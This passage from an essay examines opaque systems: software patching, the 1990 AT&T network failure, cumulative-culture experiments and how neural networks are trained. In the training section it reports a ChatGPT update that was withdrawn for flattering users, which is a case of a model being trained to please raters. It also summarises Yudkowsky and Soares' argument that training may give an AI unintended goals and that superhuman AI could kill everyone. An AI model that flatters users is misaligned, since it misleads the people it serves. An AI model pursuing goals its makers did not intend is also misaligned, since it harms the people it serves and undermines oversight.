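Minsky also described how patches make this worse. Warren Teitelman had written a program for a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the missionaries ever being outnumbered. When the program let missionaries get eaten, Teitelman could type in advice telling it to reject certain moves, without knowing much about how it measured progress or how earlier advice had changed that part. If the missionaries still got eaten, he could study the program until he understood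 the problem, or he could type in more advice. According to Minsky, a programmer who keeps patching "begins to hope instead of know". Once several people were adding advice from different terminals, none of them would understand the whole program. Since "There isn't any one programmer", it would also be misleading to say that the program does only what its programmer told it to do.

Minsky's examples suggest that people sometimes never understood their programs well, even at the start. Weizenbaum himself wrote that people program "in order to come to understand", in a passage that his granddaughter Natalie quotes against those who now leave the programming to language models. A programmer who begins with a vague idea may clarify it by writing the program, but he may also stop as soon as the program works, while the idea is still vague.

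Today's programmers also depend on code they did not write. Even the simplest program uses other people's code for common tasks such as showing text on a screen, and according to Eurozine, this borrowed code is longer than the program itself. Relying on it seems worthwhile for the same reason that the division of labour is, since a programmer who had to write or even read everything underneath her program would never finish it. The drawback becomes apparent when something goes wrong in a part she didn't know about.

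### The telephone failure of January 1990

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, about half the long-distance calls on AT&T's US telephone network began to fail, and the trouble lasted nine hours. The network routed calls through 114 large computers called switches. In December, engineers had installed new software to help switches return to service faster after a fault. A 1995 paper by Dennis Burke reconstructs what followed.

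1. A switch in New York developed a minor fault and reset itself, which took a few seconds. It sent its neighbours a signal to stop sending it calls.
2. The switch recovered and began passing calls again. With the old software it would first have sent a separate signal that it was back. The new software saved that step, and the neighbours treated the first new call as the signal.
3. When a neighbour received that call, it began to update its record of which switches were working. Sometimes a second call arrived from New York within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete.
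4. In that case the neighbour ran a faulty piece of code. The programmer had used the instruction "break", apparently to leave a small inner section of the program. In the language C, a "break" at that point leaves a larger section. The computer therefore skipped the step that prepared the data for the second call, and went on to overwrite information it needed.
5. The neighbour's error checks detected the damage, and it reset itself. Its backup processor ran the same software, so it was no protection. A few seconds later the neighbour recovered, began passing calls, and set off the same sequence in other switches.

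Engineers eventually stopped the failures by reducing the number of messages on the network, so that a second call no longer arrived so soon after the first.

In January 1990, each switch shut down briefly and restarted with clean data, as its designers intended a damaged switch to do. This is a sensible precaution for a single switch, but the recoveries spread the failure.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this sort six years earlier in *Normal Accidents*, a book he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He explained them partly by *interactive complexity*, which means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. The other cause was *tight coupling*, which means that the parts have so little slack between them that a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. The AT&T failure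 involved interactive complexity because the designers did not foresee that a recovering switch could damage a healthy one. The coupling was tight because two calls a hundredth of a second apart were enough to cause the damage, and no engineer could react in that time.

A system can have one of these features without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can hold back the water once the wall gives way, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect each other. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has a lot of slack. If two departments schedule exams in the same hall, somebody has days to find another. Perrow thought that systems with both features will occasionally have serious accidents however careful people are, and he called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. Both features help explain the Flash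 Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Perrow also argued that managers cannot remove the danger through better organisation. Staff on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways, but when the parts are tightly coupled, staff must follow a prepared procedure at once, without stopping to think. A system with both features needs both ways of working, and he believed that no organisation could provide them together.

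The AT&T failure seems to count as a normal accident, even though it would not have happened without a programming mistake that a careful colleague might have caught. The mistake explains only why one switch reset itself after two calls in quick succession. The resets spread because the mistake combined with the shortened recovery procedure, the heavy traffic and the identical software throughout the network. The code had run for about a month before these conditions came together.

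The tight coupling was mostly a reasonable tradeoff. Customers wanted their calls to connect within seconds, and a network that waited for human approval before rerouting them would have been too slow to be useful. Relying on a backup that ran the same software looks more like a mistake, at least in hindsight, because it protected against broken hardware but not bad code.

### Rules for rare cases

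A programmer who wants to know whether a year is a leap year can test whether it divides by four. This works for every year from 1901 to 2099, but fails for 1900 and 2100. The full rule has two more clauses: years that divide by 100 are not leap years, unless they also divide by 400. So the correct program is three times as long as the simple one and gives the same answers for 199 years. (The programmers of Lotus 1-2-3 evidently decided that 1900 wasn't worth the trouble.)

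Human institutions have many more exceptions than the calendar, and often nobody has written them down. Rosenberg describes a computer system that the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers soon discovered that no organised set of rules covered everything the bank did. Staff handled unusual transactions informally, often one by one, and took account of what was unusual about a client. To write the program, the designers had to turn these practices into explicit rules, which left staff less room to treat customers individually.

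While clerks handled rare cases by judgement, the bank needed no rules for them. Once a program did the work, its designers could either write rules for those cases, which made the program harder to understand, or ignore them, which made it worse at its job.

In his 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks distinguished two kinds of complexity in software. *Essential* complexity belongs to the problem itself, so any program that solves the problem must deal with it. For example, if a country taxes married and single people differently, a payroll program must ask who is married. *Accidental* complexity comes from the tools and methods programmers use, such as having to manage the computer's memory by hand, which a better programming language can do for them.

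Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single new technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up a share *s* of programmers' working time, removing them all would make programmers 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of one half would make them twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require a share of nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that the share was still so high.

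Ben Moseley and Peter Marks disagreed with Brooks in their 2006 paper *Out of the Tar Pit*, arguing that most of the complexity in large programs is accidental. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as the problem a program has to solve. Excel's false leap day isn't in the real calendar, so it seems accidental. But Brooks counted the need to fit in with existing institutions and other people's software as essential, however arbitrary they might be. For a company whose customers had thousands of Lotus files, copying the error was part of the problem to be solved.

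A large program can still be fairly easy to understand if the problem it solves has a good theory behind it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) gave the example of Mathlab, which could do more applied mathematics than many mathematicians. Programming errors aside, anyone who thought one of its answers was wrong was disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, which they could look up. He contrasted it with programs used by governments and armies, which he called "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together to make them work. Rosenberg made a similar point with MACSYMA, a huge program for solving calculus problems. Its users could understand what it was doing without reading its code, so complexity alone doesn't make a system incomprehensible.

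This is a real counterexample, but it doesn't apply to payroll. Mathematicians settled the theory of calculus long ago, while payroll depends on tax rules, such as those for company cars, that parliaments amend and that no one could derive from a theory.

Laws have also been growing. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), Katz, Coupette and colleagues measured the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the text grew by roughly half. They also treated the statutes as a network of provisions linked by cross-references, and found that the number of links had grown too. Grouping the provisions by subject showed that most of the growth came from the welfare state and the taxes that support it.

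The law's word count is a poor measure of how hard it is to follow, because a new chapter that stands alone, like a new driver in Linux, adds length without making the rest harder to understand. Cross-references are a bigger problem, because to understand one provision, a reader must also read another, which may have changed last year.

Most of this growth is hard to call a mistake. A child benefit law has to specify who receives the money when the parents live apart or the child lives abroad, and a shorter law would leave some families without an answer. But the added complexity burdens some people more than others. A large company can pay lawyers to find every exception that helps it, while a family may never learn of the one meant for them.

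### Trusting what nobody can check

An airline's computer may be clear to the reservation clerks who use it every day but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg used this example to define incomprehensibility as dependent on the context in which people use a system and the criteria by which they judge it, rather than as a property of the system alone. Her definition comes close to the definition of opacity as relative to a person and a purpose, and she reached it decades before most of the philosophers who now debate the matter.

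Rosenberg's main thesis was that the less people can understand a system, the more they are forced to trust it. Someone who cannot follow how a computer reached a result must either redo the work by other means or accept the result, and redoing it is rarely practical. She cited John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, who remarked that a well-paid employee can't afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Kemeny meant this as a point in favour of computers. Rosenberg replied that in some settings, such as military command, it is too risky to rely on a result that nobody has checked.

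But people also trust many things they don't understand, as Weber's passenger trusts the streetcar, and they are often right to. A long record of good service can justify that trust.

Rosenberg offers part of an answer. She wrote that people may know a system well enough to rely on it in normal conditions but not well enough to risk changing it. AT&T's customers had good reason to trust the network in 1989 because it had worked well for years. But that record was evidence about the old software, and a much weaker guide to what would happen after the December update. If Lehman is right that programs in use must keep changing, people can never rely on a system's record alone.

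### Why people add instead of taking away

People could reduce the damage from accretion by removing more of what they no longer need. In *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (*Nature*, 2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues tested whether people think to do this. In one experiment, participants saw a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner, and had to make it strong enough to hold a brick above a toy figure's head. They earned a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for every block they added. The best solution was to remove the single block so that the roof sat flat on the layer below.

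Only 41 per cent of the participants removed a block, compared with 61 per cent in another group who were also told that removing pieces was free. The first group could have worked this out, since they had read that only additions cost anything, so the reminder probably just made the second group think of removing a block. Across eight experiments, people were also more likely to miss such solutions when they had something else to keep in mind or fewer chances to practise. The researchers found the same tendency outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions to improve the university, only about 11 per cent of the replies proposed getting rid of something.

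Overlooking the better solution looks like a plain mistake, because the people who did it lost money. It is less certain how much this mistake explains about old software and old laws. Anyone can see what a Lego block is holding up, but an odd-looking line in a twenty-year-old program may be useless, or ten thousand spreadsheets may depend on it. G. K. Chesterton, the English writer, argued in 1929 that someone who finds a fence across a road and can't see its use should not clear it away until he has found out why people put it there. Programmers still quote this rule. Often nobody can find out any more why a line was written, so a cautious programmer leaves it in, which is reasonable even if the line is useless.

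Incentives also favour adding complexity. In *The collapse of complex software*, the software developer Nolan Lawson points out that an impressive new design is more likely to win an engineer promotion than a dull one that everybody understands. He writes that experts brought in to fix a system no one fully understands arrive with a diagram of boxes and arrows and propose adding more of them.

Lawson borrows his larger argument from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies become more complex to solve problems. They appoint officials, build canals and raise armies, and at first each step brings in far more than it costs. But people use the easiest solutions first, so later steps bring in less. A society might not notice when a new step loses money. To use invented numbers, suppose each layer of administration costs 10,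 and the first four bring in 40, 20, 10 and 5. The fourth loses money, but the four together cost 40 and bring in 75, so the administration as a whole still looks like an excellent investment, and adding a fifth seems a natural response to the next problem.

Tainter's best-known case is Rome. Plunder paid for its early conquests, but afterwards the empire had to pay for garrisons and officials out of ordinary harvests. Emperors met emergencies by putting less and less silver in the coins, and later by enlarging the army and the bureaucracy and raising taxes to pay for them. These measures kept the empire going but left it with less in reserve for the next emergency. Tainter thought that by the fifth century many of its subjects had little to gain from saving it. He defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, and thought it could even be a sensible way to economise.

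The main objection to Tainter's theory is that nobody can measure the returns on complexity. No accounts show what the last thousand Roman officials cost and what they achieved. Historians can always judge whether an empire's complexity was still worthwhile by looking at whether the empire survived, so testing the theory would require a measure of returns that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. Tainter did assemble figures for some modern activities, such as medicine and research, in which spending had risen faster than results. These support the idea of falling returns, but they come from societies that have not collapsed.

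Other scholars doubt that whole societies collapse as often as people suppose. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection mainly criticizing the writer Jared Diamond, argues that governments fell while most people carried on under new arrangements. Tainter himself later discussed how the Byzantine Empire saved itself by cutting back. After losing much of its territory in the seventh century, it simplified its army and administration, and it lasted another eight hundred years.

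The comparison is easier to check with software, because companies do abandon old systems and start again. Lawson describes a new group of software architects who draw a big red X through the whole diagram. Several readers of his essay objected that starting again often fails. One, Justin, argued that an old program is complex because people have spent many years fitting it to a complicated organisation, so a replacement may need years to catch up. Another, Kurt Guntheroth, pointed to systems, such as the public telephone network, that engineers had improved for half a century without a collapse.

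## Improving things without knowing why they work

The engineers who kept improving the telephone network usually had a reason to expect that a change would help, but people can also improve things without one. They try several versions, keep whichever works best, and base the next versions on that. This doesn't require a theory of why any version works, so after enough rounds they may have something that works very well and that none of them can explain. They never had an explanation, whereas with a payroll program people once had one and lost it.

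The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people can pass on an effective practice without understanding it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts his example of the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who eat a lot of bitter manioc, a root that gives off cyanide. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid that comes out, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A cook is safer copying her mother than testing the other steps by skipping them, because small doses of cyanide take years to do visible damage and she would probably notice nothing wrong.

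The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls doing something well without knowing why it works *competence without comprehension*. Termites, for example, build mounds that look like the towers of Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, but without the plans Gaudí had. Prospect's review of Dennett's 2017 book also lists his related ideas of reasons without reasoners and design without designers.

Competence without comprehension is easy to confuse with distributed knowledge. The specialists who built an airliner could together explain how it flies, but all the Tukanoan cooks together could not explain the two-day wait. It also matters who lacks the comprehension. Prony's calculators did not understand their work, but the mathematicians who wrote their instructions did. Cases in which nobody has the explanation are harder.

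### The wheel experiment

In a laboratory experiment reported in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without learning how it works. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things affect how quickly the wheel reaches the bottom. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and weights placed off balance, towards the top and front, give it a better start.

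French university students took part in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if they did well, and also if the next person did well. After their five attempts, they took a ten-question test. Each question showed two wheels and asked which would reach the bottom first.

In the 14 chains where students passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. Understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers out of 10, and the fifth 4.47.

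In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate, and scores again barely changed. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse. They mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

Every question on the test also offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong, as psychologists in Lyon pointed out in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would average 3.3 out of 10, while someone who guessed between the other two would average 5. An average of about 4.5 is therefore hard to interpret. The Lyon group built their own wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

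The false option can't be the whole explanation, though. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, also removed it when they ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the test rose only slightly and had no relation to wheel speed. But the theories that participants wrote got better over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels and the questions asked them to compare wheels. (Participants could also read the theory of the person before them, so some of the later ones may have copied a good theory instead of working it out.)

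The students in Lille plainly did some reasoning too. Each chain had only 25 attempts at a problem with 20,736 possible answers, and the wheels the students tried clustered in the more promising arrangements. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this kind of reasoning with the view that technology develops mostly through blind copying and the retention of whatever works. Derex and colleagues have replied that they never denied reasoning a role, and claimed only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in anyone's understanding.

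That narrower claim holds up fairly well against the criticism, because some of the evidence for it does not depend on the test. Only 6 of the 56 written theories that the Lille students passed on mentioned both factors. Most students had half of the explanation or none of it, but still got the wheel close to its maximum speed.

### Lemons and limes

People who don't know why something works may also not know when it will stop working. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the point that someone who copies a craft technique can keep succeeding while conditions stay the same, but has little guidance if the usual materials run out.

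The British navy learned to prevent scurvy, a disease that makes the gums bleed and old wounds reopen, before anyone knew why the remedy worked. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave a different remedy to each of six pairs of sick sailors, and the two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. From 1795 the navy issued lemon juice, and scurvy largely disappeared from its ships. Many doctors thought the acid in the juice cured it.

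In the 1860s the Royal Navy, which issued lemon juice to prevent scurvy, replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and the way suppliers processed and stored the juice destroyed most of it. The change seemed harmless on the theory that acid prevented scurvy, because limes are as acidic as lemons. For some years hardly anyone noticed the problem, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then in 1875 a naval expedition set out for the Arctic with plenty of lime juice, and many of its men fell ill with scurvy. Chemists identified vitamin C only in the early 1930s, and researchers took longer still to work out that the body needs it to make collagen, the protein that holds tissue together.

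The wrong theory about acid did no harm while the navy used lemons, but it gave the navy a reason to think that switching from them was safe. Similarly, a partial theory narrowed what the Lille students tried.

### How engineers train a neural network

Engineers make modern AI models this way too, improving them step by step without a theory of how the finished model should work. The models are *neural networks*, long calculations made of many simple steps. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, makes a simple adjustment such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes everything on to the next layer, which does the same. The multipliers are most of the network's *parameters*, also called weights. According to York University's *machine learning* course text, the weights determine what the network computes, and a small change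 in a weight makes a small change in the result. This lets engineers improve a network gradually.

At the start the parameters are random and the answers are useless. To improve them, engineers need an error measure, usually called the *loss* and written L, which is large when the answers are bad. A program then changes the parameters again and again by the rule

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the parameters, and the arrow means "replace with". The *gradient*, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter increases. The minus sign moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. Vizuara's *The Great Mental Models of Artificial Intelligence · Lecture Two* compares it to walking downhill in fog, where the walker can't see the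 valley but can feel which way the ground slopes.

A model with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it predicts how many minutes a bicycle ride takes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w. The only example in the data is a ride of 2 kilometres that took 10 minutes. The error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true time, so

L = (2w − 10)², and its slope is 4(2w − 10)

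Let w start at 1 and let η be 0.1.

1. The model predicts 2 minutes. The error is (2 − 10)² = 64 and the slope is 4 × (−8) = −32. The new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−32) = 4.2.
2. The model now predicts 8.4 minutes. The error is (8.4 − 10)² = 2.56 and the slope is 4 × (−1.6) = −6.4. The new w is 4.2 − 0.1 × (−6.4) = 4.84.

After two steps the prediction is 9.68 minutes and the error is about 0.1. Further steps bring w closer to 5, the true number of minutes per kilometre. The program only followed the slope and never used the idea of speed.

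Too large a step makes the error grow. With η at 0.3, the first step would take w to 10.6 and the prediction to 21.2 minutes, nearly doubling the error to about 125, and later steps would make it worse. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book on AI, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that someone who finds gradient descent simple and tries it at home will probably run into an error quickly. It took researchers decades to find the tricks that make it work on large networks.

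In a large network, the program applies the same rule to every parameter at once. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so a program that tried a small change to each one in turn would have to run the network 405 billion times to take one step. *Backpropagation* calculates all the slopes in a single pass by working backwards from the error through the layers.

A language model is first trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and its error is usually measured as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that did come next. The error is 1.61 if p is 0.2, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and zero if p is 1.

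Engineers choose the *architecture* (the number of layers and how they connect), the data, the objective (the error that training should reduce), and settings such as η, but training determines the parameters' values. In the bicycle model, the meaning of w is obvious, but nobody could say what a randomly chosen parameter in Llama is for.

Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model a helpful assistant, so companies train it further. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a podcast interview, Soares describes two kinds of further training. In one, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers that get a thumbs-up more likely. In the other, the model makes many attempts at a problem, writing out its working, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This second kind is the closest to the wheel experiment, because the model produces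 different versions and a program keeps what worked.

Training strengthens whatever gets a high score, which may not be what the engineers intended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also blames flattery on training. People often give better ratings to answers that please them, so training can make a model flattering without any engineer wanting it.

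### What "grown" means

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inside of neural networks, likes to say that people grow these models instead of programming them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, he compared the architecture to a scaffold that the network grows on and the objective to a light that it grows towards. Engineers make both, but they do not write what grows. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has borrowed Olah's phrase about growing models.

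In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI better than people at every mental task would probably kill everyone. The chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" supplies a premise for this argument, that engineers have limited control over something they don't understand. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between growing and crafting to explain why experts sometimes disagree about whether anybody understands AI. Engineers write code that people can read, but that code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI and is not the AI itself. An engineer who hears that nobody understands AI may think the claim is about the code, and be indignant.

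Soares contrasts trained models with ordinary software, where programmers can trace a fault to the lines that caused it. Minsky's examples suggest that this was never as easy as it sounds, but after the telephone failure of 1990, engineers did find the misplaced "break" and could correct it. When a trained model gives a bad answer, there is no faulty line of code for engineers to find and correct.

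The word "grown" can mislead in other ways. A seed's genes largely determine what kind of plant it will become, whereas a network starts from random numbers and gets nearly everything from the data and objectives that engineers chose. Engineers can also copy a model exactly, or return to an earlier version and train it differently, which a gardener can't do with a plant.

Engineers also adjust the training process by trial and error. In a 2020 paper on changes to one component of language models, the Google researcher Noam Shazeer reported that the changes helped, offered no explanation, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Llama and many other models now use one of his variants. So both the finished model and some of the choices engineers made in producing it are hard to explain.

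### Four ways of selecting

Training is one of several processes that improve things by keeping what works.

| Process | What varies | What selects | How fast | Can anyone explain a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft tradition | Recipes and tools | Makers and users, who copy what seems to work | Years to generations | Makers can usually explain how, but not always why |
| Market selection | Firms' products and methods | Profit, which depends largely on what customers buy | Months to decades | Usually, though the reason given may be wrong |
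| Natural selection | Genes | Survival and reproduction | One round per generation | Biologists often can, long afterwards |
| Training a network | Every parameter | The error measure, and later the ratings and task scores | Up to a million or so updates in a few months | Researchers sometimes can, after much study |

These processes differ most in how much guidance they have before selection begins. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Craftsmen and managers have some idea of what might work, as the Lille students did. In the first stage of training, a program calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, so chance plays very little part in the search.

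Training and natural selection also differ in how much each round can change. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that natural selection had to fit everything it contributed to the human brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Training sets each parameter directly, and Llama's parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a thousand times as much space. They infer that training can store a vast number of particular patterns, while natural selection has to favour compact solutions. Their "wild guess" is that this also explains why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them.

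Yudkowsky and Soares also use natural selection to argue that training won't give a model the goals its makers intended. One critic replies in *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* that training a model for a task is closer to breeding. A breeder picks animals to serve a purpose, as engineers pick an objective, whereas nobody picked the standard by which evolution shaped people. Breeding seems the better comparison on that point, but it is only partly reassuring, because farmers who bred chickens to grow fast also unintentionally gave them weak legs.

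Markets also select without a breeder. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive whether or not their managers know what made them profitable, and that other firms then copy them. A firm may copy the wrong thing, because it is hard to tell which of a rival's habits made the money. Engineers can more easily test which features matter, because they can train two models that differ in one respect and compare the errors. Feedback is slowest in crafts where the harm comes late, as it does in preparing manioc.

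The last column of the table bears most directly on opacity. A process that needs no understanding can still produce parts that people later understand. Nobody designed the heart, but in 1628 the English physician William Harvey showed that it pumps blood around the body in a circuit. Researchers have likewise found some recognisable parts in neural networks, such as units that respond to curves in a picture.

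## How people cope with systems they do not understand

People mostly have to rely on markets, software and laws without waiting for an explanation of how they work, just as physicians treated patients for centuries before Harvey showed what the heart does. To manage, engineers divide systems into parts, officials summarise them, and nearly everyone relies on experts, test results and emergency stops. Each method depends on conditions that people often take for granted, and can fail badly when those conditions don't hold.

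### Dividing a system into parts

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the advantage of building things from stable units through a story about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Their watches have about 1,000 pieces each, and whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down his work. Tempus builds each watch in one long sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora assembles ten pieces into a unit that stays together when he puts it down, then ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch.

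Simon worked out the difference for a 1 per cent chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding any one piece.

1. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 pieces in a row without a call. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so he needs some 23,000 attempts.
2. Hora needs only ten quiet additions at a time. The chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so nine of his attempts in ten succeed.
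3. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself.
4. A call costs Tempus about 100 pieces' worth of work on average, and Hora about five.

Simon combined these figures to compare the two assembly times:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.90/0.00004) ≈ 4,000

Simon's ratio is roughly twice the true one, which an exact calculation puts at about 2,000. He counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, the number lost when an attempt is interrupted, but most attempts succeed and use all ten. If adding a piece takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus in about 19 years of full-time work.

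Simon used the story mainly to explain how complex organisms could evolve in the time available. But units that hold together also help people understand a system, because a person can study one unit, set it aside, and later treat it as a single piece.

This works only if the units don't affect each other much. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others in the long run, so someone studying one part can ignore most of the details of the rest.

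Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose, with invented temperatures, that one room has cubicles at 14 and 22 degrees and another has cubicles at 24 and 28. A few hours later, the first room is at about 18 degrees throughout and the second at about 26. After several days, the whole building is at 22. After the first few hours, an engineer can track the building's temperatures with one thermometer in each room.

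Departments in an organisation are a bit like these rooms, since people mostly deal with others in their own department. Simon thought the same of industries, with the large exception that household spending links almost all of them. If canneries dismiss workers, shops and cinemas in the same town lose customers.

Engineers can also create this kind of separation deliberately. The philosopher Julian Newman argues that well-designed software isn't opaque, because programmers can find and correct errors one module at a time. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that good design also creates opacity, because programmers hide details that the computer needs but the module's users do not. Both sides have a point, since anyone with access can inspect the hidden details but has to know which module contains them.

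AT&T's engineers could test each switch separately, but in the 1990 failure the switches affected one another so quickly that treating them as independent was of no use.

Simon also raised a doubt about his own theory. If some important systems are complex without dividing into parts, people may lack the memory and calculating power to analyse them, and may not even notice them. The world might then look more orderly than it is. He thought his argument about evolution explained at least half of why complex things seem to come in neat levels, but he left open how much of that order is an illusion.

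### Keeping a summary and discarding the rest

Macaques signal submission to stronger members of their troop, so each animal can predict who would win a fight without remembering every fight it has seen. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives this as a simple case of coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a simpler summary. People in a village can do something similar through gossip, but a society of millions needs prices, censuses and official forms.

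All of these rely on the omitted details not mattering for the decision. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott collected cases in which they did matter. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured trees to find out how much timber the state's woods would yield. They ignored nearly everything else, including the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers collected.

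The foresters then changed the woods to suit their tables. They planted Norway spruce in straight rows, all the same age, and cleared away the undergrowth. The first crop grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. In later generations yields often fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and storms and insects did more damage. A spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the foresters who made the mistake did not live to see these losses.

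The measurements did harm mainly because the foresters had the power to use them as a plan for the woods. Scott also describes simplifications that protect weaker people. In France before the Revolution, measures differed from place to place, and a lord could increase his peasants' rent by enlarging the basket used to measure it. Standard units later prevented lords from doing this.

The people who design or apply a summary may also gain from it at the expense of others. In *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon describes how this happened in Chicago's grain trade. Farmers used to ship their wheat in sacks, and each load stayed separate until someone bought it. In the 1850s the city's Board of Trade sorted wheat into a few grades. Warehouses called elevators could then pour all the wheat of one grade into the same bin, and a merchant in New York could buy thousands of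 bushels without looking at them. Honest traders benefited from knowing what they were buying, but elevator owners could also profit by mixing wheat of different grades.

To use invented figures, suppose top-grade wheat must weigh at least 59 pounds a bushel and sells for a dollar a bushel, while the next grade sells for 90 cents. An elevator owner buys 100 bushels weighing 61 pounds each as top grade and 100 weighing 57 pounds each as second grade, paying 190 dollars in all. Mixed together, they average 59 pounds, so he can sell all 200 bushels as top grade for 200 dollars. He earns ten dollars because the heavier wheat was two pounds a bushel over the minimum, and he paid the farmer nothing for that extra weight.

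The owner could do this because he knew what was in his bins and the price depended only on the grade. Farmers felt the elevators were stealing from them, but according to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. In 1871 Illinois took over grain inspection.

### Trusting experts and institutions

The New York merchant had to trust the Chicago inspectors. In a 1968 book, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity. Someone who trusts her bank does not work out every way it might fail. She acts as if most of those failures won't happen, which leaves her free to plan for the rest. Luhmann thought that trust in a large system differs from trust in a friend because it includes trust in the system's internal controls. A customer who can't check the bank's accounts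 assumes that somebody else does.

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens uses the term *expert systems* for the bodies of technical knowledge that organise much of daily life. When he climbs the stairs at home, he relies less on the particular builder than on what builders in general know. Most people encounter this knowledge only at *access points*, where they meet a doctor, a bank clerk or a cabin crew. A calm crew reassures nervous passengers, although its calm is weak evidence about the condition of the engines.

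Trust of this kind is reasonable if the experts understand the matter, have no strong reason to mislead anyone, and work where others can catch their mistakes. Rating agencies such as Moody's met none of these conditions well when they graded American mortgage securities before 2008. Banks combined thousands of home loans into pools and sold investors shares of the repayments. Some of these securities ranked above others, so their owners would lose money only after the owners of lower-ranked ones had lost theirs. The agencies gave many of the high-ranked securities their best grade, AAA. Few investors could examine thousands of mortgages, so most relied on the grade.

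The risk of such a security depends heavily on whether borrowers get into trouble at the same time. As a simplified example, take one that loses money only if mortgages go bad in three different cities, and let the chance be 5 per cent in each. If the cities have nothing to do with each other, the chance of a loss is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

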